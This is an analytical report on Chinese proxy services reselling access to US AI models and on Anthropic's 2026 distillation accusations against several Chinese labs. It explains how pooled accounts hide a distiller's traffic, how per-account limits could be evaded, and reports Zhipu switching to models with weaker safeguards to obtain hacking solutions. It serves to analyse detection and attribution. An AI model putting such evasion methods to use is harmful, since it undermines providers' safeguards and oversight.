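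Account farms register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other businesses supply what they need for registration and payment. A proxy service buys access to these accounts, forwards its customers' requests and collects their money. Smaller resellers buy wholesale from the proxy service. Qian found that hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one part, it is easy to replace.

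Customers of proxy services typically pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, and some pay even less. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a post for the security company Vectoral, Lenhard (2026) found $3,333 of Anthropic credit on sale for 425 yuan, or about $60. These services can charge so little because they exploit promotional credit, split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers and sometimes use stolen payment cards. They may also deliver a cheaper model than the customer ordered, or sell records of what customers wrote.

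The trade is large and fairly open. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, an occupant told the reporters of The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 proxy servers in eight days of scanning and later raised its count to more than 80,000, according to Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*. (One business can run many servers, and the rise may partly reflect better scanning.)

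Chinese AI companies have a similar problem. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI products, 93% of them created in 2026. The free web versions of DeepSeek and Qwen were among the most common sources. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 forbid at least one of the practices involved. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June 2026 about the risk of leaks and illicit data trading when using proxy services.

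### How a request loses its sender

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a proxy service handles a request. The customer sends the request with a key that the service issued. The service checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with the provider and forwards the request with that account's credentials, so the provider never receives the customer's key. The service then passes the answer back to the customer.

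A service can send many customers' requests through shared accounts without intending to deceive anyone. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs for forwarding requests and found that none tied a customer to a particular provider account by default. Legitimate routing services also pool requests this way, including OpenRouter, which reports 10 million users.

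A proxy service can hide a laboratory's requests among those of its other customers. In February 2026, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts. Suppose, with invented traffic figures, that this network handles 5 million requests a day, 100,000 of them from a laboratory. If the proxy service spreads all requests evenly, each account sends about 250 a day, of which about five come from the laboratory. Someone reviewing a single account would see about 245 requests from students and programmers, and five that could pass for theirs. The model provider can detect the laboratory only by searching the whole cluster of accounts.

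Qian criticises Anthropic and the White House for treating proxy networks as something Chinese laboratories designed for distillation. The White House warned in April 2026 of distillation through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Qian is right that the number of accounts is a poor measure of the amount of distillation. In the invented example, the laboratory sends 2% of the requests but uses all 20,000 accounts. Anthropic did, however, acknowledge that the network it described also carried unrelated customers' requests.

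### Customers may not get the model they pay for

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for proxy services in the code that researchers publish with their papers. They started with 92 projects that used language-model APIs, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 called an unofficial service. They then searched GitHub for the same web addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers. People who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

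They then tested three popular services, each selling eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A classifier that recognises models by their answers identified a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases (46%). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the three services.

The 46% may overstate how often the services swapped models. At two services, the classifier identified "GPT-5" as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet those services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is implausibly high for a model that size. Either GPT-5 was answering under unusual settings, or the services used a substitute that wasn't among the models the classifier could identify. The classifier's error rate was low in a controlled test, but that test included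 only models it could identify.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists. The researchers bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 services and compared the answers to knowledge questions with those from the official APIs. They flagged seven of the ten cheap services for behaving differently, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, this difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model gained or lost a flag. They included only services with an English interface that accepted cards or PayPal, so the results are probably weak evidence about the transfer stations most Chinese developers use.

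A laboratory that collects data through a proxy service may therefore train on answers from a model it did not choose. It could pay for 100,000 Claude answers, unknowingly get 40,000 of them from a cheap open-weight model, and train on the full set. An investigator who later tested the trained model would find a mixture of styles that matched no single suspected teacher model.

### MiniMax's undisclosed proxy service

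Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company. The shell has no obvious link to MiniMax and doesn't disclose its owner. It sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and offers no Chinese model, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax set up the service to collect users' exchanges with American models and train on them.

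Such a service would suit a distiller well. Its customers write the prompts for their own work, so the requests lack the repetitive structure that Anthropic looks for. The customers also pay to use the service. If 5,000 customers each sent 40 requests a day (both numbers are invented), the service would collect 13 million exchanges in 65 days, as many as Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February.

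The evidence Anthropic published supports its conclusion less firmly than it first appears to. People in China can buy Chinese models directly, so any reseller there might sell only American ones. Listing MiniMax as the only Chinese model could also have revealed the reseller's owner, which may explain the otherwise odd choice to leave out its own product. MiniMax had to hide its ownership even if it only wanted the income, because Anthropic would have banned a reseller that it knew belonged to MiniMax.

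The best reason to believe Anthropic is that MiniMax had already harvested Claude's answers on a large scale, so it was unlikely to ignore the ones passing through its own servers. Anthropic published no direct proof, such as a record of the service storing exchanges and sending them to MiniMax's training team. It also didn't name the shell company or explain how it had traced the company to MiniMax.

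### SenseTime's purchased transcripts

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, used transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude in its distillation pipeline, according to Anthropic. It had bought them from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic says proxy operators often save conversations without their users' knowledge or consent.

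Systematic resale of this kind was still unverified when Qian wrote about the market in May 2026. Several Chinese developers had said that cheap access merely attracted customers and that the real profit came from the logs. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source were also circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. By July, Uren (2026) was citing Qian's article in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and describing the sale of logs as a fact. Anthropic's report is better evidence because it names a buyer, though it gives no vendor, price or number of transcripts.

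A provider cannot use its logs to trace bought transcripts to a laboratory, because the laboratory never queried the provider for them. Suppose a programmer in Shenzhen uses a proxy service in May to ask Claude to fix a bug. The service saves the exchange and sells it to a data vendor in June, and a laboratory buys it in July. The provider's logs show one ordinary request from someone who wanted a bug fixed. Even a perfect analysis of that request could not identify the laboratory, which was not involved when the request was made.

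The four links of proof now involve different parties. The programmer had access, the proxy service collected the data, and the laboratory is responsible only for use and effect. An accuser would have to trace the data through every sale, relying on the records of businesses that have good reason not to share them. Closing the account would not help, because the data has already been copied. The vendor can also sell the same transcript to several laboratories, so a provider can no longer use its count of exchanges to put an upper limit on how many models were trained on them.

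Anthropic didn't explain how it found out, but SenseTime had also used Claude to write the distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Code that loads the purchased transcripts may well have passed through Claude, which would have given Anthropic evidence of their use that a provider almost never gets. If SenseTime had written its pipeline with another company's coding assistant, Anthropic might have learned nothing.

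### What the provider loses and what survives

Proxy services and transcript vendors are two of several intermediaries, and a request can pass through more than one. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese laboratories also route requests through cloud companies and third-party aggregators that automatically obscure users' metadata.

| Intermediary or arrangement | What the provider loses | What may survive |
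|---|---|---|
| Proxy service | The customer's name, location and payment details | Addresses and payment methods that its accounts share |
| Switching between accounts | Whole sessions | Overlapping text and coordinated timing |
| Cloud platform | Direct view of the customer's account and billing | The cloud company's records, if it shares them |
| Routing service that strips metadata | Details of the customer's device and software | The content of the prompts |
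| Account whose text the provider does not keep | Old prompts and answers to search | Metadata and checks made as each request arrives |
| Transcript vendor | All contact with the laboratory | Documents, insiders or the laboratory's own mistakes |

A provider can reconstruct a session more easily than it can identify the person behind it. A proxy service may send successive steps of one conversation through different accounts. But coding assistants resend the earlier steps with each request, so if a request from one account contains a long exchange that another account has just had, the provider can link the two.

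Repeated text may also expose the proxy service itself. Wu and colleagues found that five of the services they tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. If those services add hidden text to every request, the provider would find the same long passage in accounts that otherwise look unrelated. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the services were adding text or only inflating the count.

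In one case in Anthropic's September report, the content of the requests revealed far more about the customer than the metadata did. The account had a randomly generated email address and was used through anonymising servers in the United States. Its logins were traced to proxies it shared with a banned account farm, and Anthropic found that a reseller was using it to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. From the text, Anthropic could still pick out one customer, who had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. Distillation prompts rarely include the details about people and their plans found in a grant application, so attribution depends heavily on staff mistakes, such as leaving metadata that matched Moonshot employees' public profiles.

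Some businesses use accounts without data retention, where the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers, usually to protect confidential information. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but if it becomes suspicious of a prompt in June, it can't search May's prompts for variants. Anthropic listed abuse of such accounts among the ways state-linked biology researchers evade its controls, and they would be just as useful to a distiller.

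Outsiders can see some traffic that the provider cannot. Team Cymru observed more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to 304 proxy servers in the United States. Seventeen of the servers sent about 81 GB directly to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 GB back. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they had no access to the content. Ordinary coding assistants would produce the same imbalance, because they send far more text than they receive. If the 1.4 GB was uncompressed text, it contained at most about 350 million tokens, far fewer than the billions that Moonshot and MiniMax probably collected.

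Payments are another source of evidence that doesn't depend on the provider. Cryptocurrency helps finance this market, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), and many cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly. These records can link two businesses, but they can't show whether one bought access, accounts or transcripts from the other.

### Countermeasures and how quickly sellers return

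In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. By September, it could require these checks for accounts that showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed them. It had earlier tightened verification for educational, security-research and startup accounts, the types that fraudsters exploited most.

An identity check confirms that an account is tied to a real person, but it can't show who will use the account afterwards. Qian reports that sellers already buy other people's identities, mostly from poorer countries. A check may therefore make accounts more expensive without helping the provider identify the laboratory using them.

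Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all at once. It shares technical indicators, such as network addresses, with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities. Team Cymru has given providers the addresses of the proxy servers it found. Sharing helps most when a laboratory uses the same proxy network to reach several providers, because one company's discovery can expose accounts at another. It is less useful for identifying the laboratory, because several laboratories may share a network. For example, Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba also used.

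The available evidence suggests that sellers recover quickly from bans. Qian writes that the suppliers behind a banned account can set up a new proxy "within hours", though part of her research was informal conversations. Anthropic reported that new accounts replace banned ones, and that Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after losing the first. The US agencies describe software that switches routes automatically when a provider blocks one. None of these sources includes a measured recovery time.

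Successful bans should make access scarcer and more expensive, so prices are an indirect measure of whether bans work. In late June 2026, more than two months after the identity checks began, Lenhard found ten proxy services with median discounts of at least 94%. Supply was evidently still plentiful, unless the cheapest services were mostly selling substitutes.

Uren expects government action against the market to have little effect, because ordinary users finance it and the logs are only a by-product. A successful case against one laboratory would leave the sellers with nearly all their customers. Feldman (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government has the tools to pursue the resellers. Pursuing them might reduce the supply of new transcripts, but it would not affect those that laboratories have already bought.

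The countermeasures also affect people who have never distilled anything. In the invented network above, closing all 20,000 accounts would stop the laboratory's 100,000 daily requests along with 4.9 million from other people. Many of those people, such as a student in Beijing who wants help with an essay, are breaking Anthropic's regional rules but not distilling. Closing accounts can also cut off companies that have broken no rule, because proxy services sometimes use stolen API keys. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routing services, 18 of which misused credentials that passed through them.

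Honest users also give up some privacy. If Anthropic's systems wrongly flag someone, that person must provide an ID and a selfie to keep their account. If providers stopped offering accounts without data retention, they could search old requests for signs of distillation, but they would also store text that hospitals and law firms now deliberately keep off the providers' servers.

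## Anthropic's 2026 findings on Alibaba and six other labs

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime (which bought transcripts) and MiniMax (which used a shell company). Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest. Anthropic had already described it in a June letter to US senators, but in September it counted more than five times as many exchanges.

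### Two counts of Alibaba's campaign

Anthropic sent the letter, dated 10 June, to the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee ahead of a hearing on AI. Reuters saw a copy, and Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports the letter's figures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning abilities. In September, Anthropic added that Alibaba had taken the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

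| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
| Exchanges | Over 28.8 million | Over 151 million |
| Average per day | About 640,000 | About 1.6 million |
| Fraudulent accounts | Almost 25,000 | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, an unstated number in a second |

Growth alone could explain the gap. The September count includes 56 days after the letter's count ended. If all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May and early June, the other 122 million came in those 56 days, at about 2.2 million a day. If the letter's exchanges all took place in April, the rate over those 56 days was 2.7 million a day. Both rates are below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported. But Alibaba would have had to average at least 70% of its peak for those eight weeks, when Anthropic already knew about the campaign.

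Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed. It dated the letter five days after the end of the period it covered, so it had little time to trace every account. Ten days of traffic at the peak rate would exceed the letter's total for more than six weeks. Anthropic does not say when the peak came, but if traffic in May was close to that rate, the letter's total left out much of it.

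The account figures make this explanation harder to assess. The letter's 25,000 accounts are about five times the number in the first pool. If the other 20,000 were the second pool, Anthropic had found both pools by June. If they were instead other accounts run by the same proxy services, some may not have been used for Alibaba.

Or Anthropic may have changed what it counted. Alibaba also used Claude for AI research, such as developing reinforcement-learning environments and studying model architectures, and Anthropic does not say whether either total includes those requests. It seems to count broadly, since its total for distillation by Zhipu includes millions of requests that only cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected.

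Growth is the simplest explanation and probably accounts for most of the gap. Anthropic could test this by publishing the number of exchanges it now attributes to Alibaba between 1 May and 5 June. If that number is well above 28.8 million, the June count was incomplete or based on a narrower definition.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when that paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and said Chinese companies had relied on lawful data. They also mentioned the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over its use of their books. Neither Tian's comments nor the payment bears on whether Alibaba ran the accounts.

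In July, Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code. According to *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (Hale, 2026), the tool had been tracking whether its users were in China. Some of Alibaba's staff had probably been using it, since companies rarely ban a tool that nobody uses. That fits the research use Anthropic described, but it is little evidence for or against distillation, which doesn't require Claude Code.

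### Customers who asked one model and got another

Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, according to Anthropic. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's hidden reasoning from them for training. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, so the requests relayed in those ten days equaled only about 1% of that number.

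DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, which developers can connect to different companies' models, and relayed those from certain users to Claude Opus. It also took hidden reasoning. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February. Lambert's argument that DeepSeek had collected too little to matter doesn't hold for a dataset of that size.

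Relaying a request and training on the answer are separate acts, as 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, and the distinction affects what Anthropic has to prove. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), accuses Anthropic of grouping breach of contract, fake accounts and silent relaying under the label "distillation attack" to encourage US legislation. Moonshot might have relayed requests because it was short of computing capacity or because Claude gave better answers. Anthropic can't see whether Moonshot kept a copy of an answer after sending it to the customer. The hidden reasoning is better evidence of collection, because Moonshot would not have needed it just to answer Kimi's customers.

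Relayed requests are hard to recognise as distillation because they come from real people doing real work, but their content can reveal that something is wrong. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to China's military, submitted surveillance data about one person from cameras in Chengdu. An engineer working for a large state-owned company exposed working login credentials. DeepSeek relayed requests containing credentials for a Russian government database. These people are unlikely to have chosen to send such material to an American company, which supports Anthropic's view that they didn't know where it was going. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that it relayed their requests.

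Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours, according to 林. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the September report in general terms as a smear, according to Now財經台's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

Relaying also makes model-side evidence less reliable. An investigator who tests Kimi through Moonshot's service may partly be testing Claude. If Moonshot relayed 5% of requests (an invented figure), 1,000 test prompts would return about 50 answers written by Claude. Some might name Claude as their author, and all would match its style, even if Kimi had never trained on Claude's output. Tests of DeepSeek run through a coding tool would be at particular risk. Investigators can avoid the problem by downloading the model and running it independently, but only if the company has published its parameters.

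### Xiaomi and Zhipu

Xiaomi also used its customers' conversations. It saved whole sessions between customers and its own MiMo models, then put them through Claude to produce training data, but Anthropic found no sign that it showed customers Claude's answers. Claude reconstructed the software environments developers had been working in, turned long conversations into cleaner examples, wrote simulated sessions between a developer and a model, and judged answers. Anthropic observed over 400,000 exchanges through more than 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April.

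Anthropic says Xiaomi "may have" planned its free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro, and the trial's extension, partly to attract foreign developers whose sessions it could use. Most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing would be the same if Xiaomi had run the trial as ordinary marketing and only later thought of using the data.

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, took hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 to train its GLM models. Over ten days in June, it rotated through 273 accounts, and Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to it. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of these to clean the outputs it had collected, but counted only 770,609 exchanges, about a quarter of the total, in the cleaning program. Either Zhipu also cleaned data in other ways or the two figures measure different things. Zhipu's total for 17 days in June and July was 3.4 million exchanges.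 If those 17 days include the ten in June, the other seven added only about 400,000.

Zhipu also wanted to improve its models' hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3. Its researchers turned public data about software vulnerabilities into puzzles, collected solutions from another US company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. The other company could see someone solving security puzzles, which many legitimate researchers do, while Anthropic could see someone grading solutions that Claude hadn't written. Because the work was split between two models, neither company would know the size or purpose of the whole project unless they compared records. Anthropic does not say whether they did, or how it learned where the solutions came from.

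### What a limit on each account can catch

The campaigns spread their requests very differently. The last column assumes that every account was active throughout the period.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu's cleaning program | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
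| Alibaba in the June letter | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relaying | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

A limit of 500 requests a day on each account would have blocked about 40% of Alibaba's traffic at its peak of 3 million requests a day, but none of the other activity if each lab spread its requests evenly across its accounts. Alibaba could have avoided the limit by using 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500. With 25,000 accounts, each would have sent only 120 requests a day, which a programmer with a coding assistant can easily do. The limit would have to be about five requests a day to restrict Moonshot's relaying, and almost nobody would pay for Claude on those terms.

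Moonshot's figure may be misleadingly low. The 5,380 accounts belonged to a proxy network that may have had other customers, whose requests would also count toward any limit on an account. Accounts may also have lasted less than ten days. If the average account lasted two days before Anthropic closed it, it relayed about 28 requests a day, which is still unremarkable.

Per-account limits make distillation more expensive because a lab needs more accounts to collect the same amount of data. Each extra account also gives the provider another chance to link the accounts through a shared payment card or network address. Once the provider has linked them, it can limit their combined requests instead, and 30,000 requests a day from what seems to be one customer are much easier to notice than six from a single account. But this limit doesn't cover any account the provider fails to link.

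### What happened after the bans

Alibaba's first pool of accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Anthropic does not say how long Alibaba's move took or how much data Alibaba lost during it. If Alibaba had been sending 2 million requests a day and lost six hours, it would have missed 500,000 exchanges, about 0.3% of its total from May to July. A ban would have to keep Alibaba out for days to make much difference to a training dataset, unless the lost requests were for something it couldn't get later.

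The move itself can be evidence. If one pool stops sending requests at noon and another starts sending similar tasks at a similar rate an hour later, the same customer is probably behind both, since the provider chose when to impose the ban and a coincidence is unlikely. But some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A proxy service that loses one pool might move all its customers to another at once, and the jump in traffic would then identify the service rather than the lab. To separate the customers, Anthropic would have to compare their requests before and after the ban, and it has not published such a comparison.

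Zhipu first tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards against such requests degraded the results. Zhipu employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Despite Fable's safeguards, Zhipu still got solutions from another provider.

### How Anthropic could know what trained Qwen

Anthropic's most specific claim about Alibaba is that transcripts of Claude's answers were used to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic names the student models here, which it had not done for MiniMax in February, but it gives no evidence for the claim and does not explain how it reached it.

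The most likely source is Alibaba's own work with Claude, which it used to help develop the internal infrastructure it builds models on. An engineer who asks a coding assistant to fix a training script has to let it read the script, and perhaps also the settings, data folder names and error messages. For example, if a settings file for a model named Qwen 3.7 listed a folder of Claude transcripts as 8% of the training data, Alibaba would have sent Anthropic evidence that it was training on Claude's answers.

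Even such a file would show only a plan. The team might have removed the folder the next day, or trained a test version that it never released. A log from a completed run would be stronger evidence, especially if Anthropic could match it to the released model. If an engineer asked Claude to chart the test scores of two versions of Qwen, one trained with the transcripts and one without, Anthropic would also have evidence of how the transcripts affected the scores. Anthropic has not said that it saw any of these things.

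Requests to judge or filter data, like those from Zhipu and Xiaomi, reveal less. As in OpenAI's case against DeepSeek, they show that someone is preparing training data but not which model will be trained on it. Claude may also reject most of the examples it is given.

Anthropic could also have tested the released Qwen models for traces of the harvested answers, or heard from an insider or another company. The type of evidence matters because outsiders could repeat a test on any Qwen model with public parameters, but would have to trust Anthropic's reading of private code.

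Anthropic also does not say when Alibaba trained the three Qwen versions. Its count of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba covers May to July. Any version finished before May could have learned only from earlier exchanges, so the count would not measure how much Claude data went into it. A version finished before Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 could not have learned from either of the two models that Anthropic says Alibaba targeted.

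Alibaba could have kept such evidence from Anthropic by writing its training code with its own model, Qwen. It apparently used Claude instead, which suggests that its engineers found Claude more useful or weren't worried about Anthropic reading what they sent.

Anthropic's only evidence on whether the data improved Qwen is its own research, which found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these labs harvested. The report includes no figures from those experiments. The finding makes it plausible that Qwen benefited, but the size of any benefit would depend on the quality of Alibaba's other training data and how much of Claude's output survived Alibaba's filters. Anthropic has published nothing about either.

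## The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3

Anthropic named the Qwen models that it believed had learned from Claude, but the most specific claim that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had learned from a particular model came from the White House. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in China). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot claimed that it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced AI model widely available, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. The Information reported that K3 also beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard from Arena, a company that ranks AI models.

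### Moonshot's denial and the White House's charge

Rumours that Moonshot had distilled other models to make K3 began almost at once. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, denied to reporters that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and said its improvement came from original changes to its architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*).

Huang's denial does not rule out some distillation. A company can design a new architecture and still train it on a rival's answers, because the architecture affects how efficiently a model learns and the data affect what it learns. Huang also said that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, makes training on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training on 40 trillion would otherwise be. If K3 was trained on 20 trillion tokens, including all 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes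 to Moonshot from May to July, Claude's answers would make up about 0.1% of the total, assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange. As in DeepSeek's case, a small share could still matter.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of US models and could switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. He gave no details of how the government knew, and Moonshot had not responded when CyberScoop published *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

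A provider can see requests move from one set of accounts to another, but it normally can't see the internal platform that Moonshot allegedly used to move them. Somebody may have inferred the platform's existence from the traffic. Or the government may have had a source inside the company, an intercepted document, or code that Moonshot's engineers had shown to an American coding assistant. Any of these three would be much better evidence than an inference from traffic, but Kratsios's post doesn't indicate what the claim is based on.

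Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot trained its models on GB300 servers, which use some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that it had either recently acquired the servers or used them through Thailand. If he was right, better hardware would account for some of K3's quality, leaving less to attribute to distillation.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By contrast, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist".

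The next day, a number of AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). They objected that the government had not justified its claim, and that training on a model's outputs isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in them. The first objection was fair, since Kratsios had given outsiders nothing they could check. The second matters legally but doesn't help determine whether K3 learned from Fable.

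### Fifteen days

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." K3 launched on 16 July, but the larger problem with Xian's argument is that the 1 July release was Fable's second.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users |
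| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 27 July | Moonshot's planned date for publishing K3's parameters |

The Fable dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users until the government lifted the controls. By the time K3 came out, Fable had been public for about three days in June and another 15 in July. Anyone who saved its answers in June had 34 days to train on them before K3's release.

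Xian is right that Moonshot could not have built K3 from scratch in 15 days, and it almost certainly couldn't have done so in the 37 days after Fable's first release either. K3's architecture and most of its training must have come earlier. But developers usually train a model on a teacher model's answers near the end of the process, and that stage can be very short.

If Moonshot collected 500,000 answers from Fable, averaging 2,000 tokens each, this would have taken two days at the average rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot from May to July, about 250,000 exchanges a day. The answers would contain 1 billion tokens, one twenty-thousandth of the 20 trillion in the main training run. If that run took 90 days (an invented figure), the same machines working at the same speed would process the answers in about six and a half minutes, and a hundredth of the machines would need about 11 hours.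 Moonshot would probably make several passes over the data, and it would spend far longer filtering the answers and testing the result than training on them. Even so, the work could just fit into two weeks and would fit easily into five.

Using Fable as a grader in reinforcement learning would be harder to fit into the available time, because K3 would first have to write all the attempts for Fable to score.

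The dates thus make it very unlikely that Fable gave K3 most of its ability, but they don't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers. Moonshot could also have kept adjusting the model after launch, since it did not plan to publish the parameters until 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Xian's argument also doesn't apply to the broader charge that Moonshot had distilled "U.S. models", because older Claude and GPT models had been available for much longer.

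### Fable or Opus

Nobody has published a log, test result or document that links K3 to Fable in particular. Anthropic is best placed to do so. Its September report covers May to July, including every day Fable was on sale before K3's launch, but ties Moonshot mainly to Claude's Opus models. If Moonshot had taken millions of answers from Fable, Anthropic's newest and most valuable model, Anthropic would have had good reason to make that its main accusation.

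Opus answers some requests sent to Fable, because when Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead and notifies the user. The version of Fable that returned in July also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is the kind of work a distiller would want. If the safeguards blocked 10% of 500,000 coding requests (again an invented figure), someone trying to distil Fable would get 50,000 answers from Opus. But the safeguards would have had to block most of Moonshot's requests to explain why Opus dominates Anthropic's account. It seems more likely that Moonshot mostly used Opus, and that Kratsios or whoever briefed him named Anthropic's best-known model.

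The only published test of K3 is also evidence against Fable as the source. Thairath Online's *Researchers Penetrate AI Thought Processes* (2026) reports that in August, Alexander Panfilov and other researchers compared several models' reasoning on 90 questions. They found that K3's reasoning resembled that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek's did not, but they did not conclude that distillation had occurred.

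As with R1, a match in hidden reasoning is better evidence than a match in writing style, but it can't show whether Moonshot queried the models itself or bought transcripts. If the researchers tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, the service could also have distorted the result by relaying requests to another model.

DeepSeek is also an awkward model to compare K3 with, because OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse it of distillation. If they are right about the version the researchers tested, the comparison can miss a distilled model. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show the resemblance either. That helps, but estimating the false-alarm rate reliably would require testing many more models that had learned from neither teacher.

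### OpenAI's disclosure on 30 September

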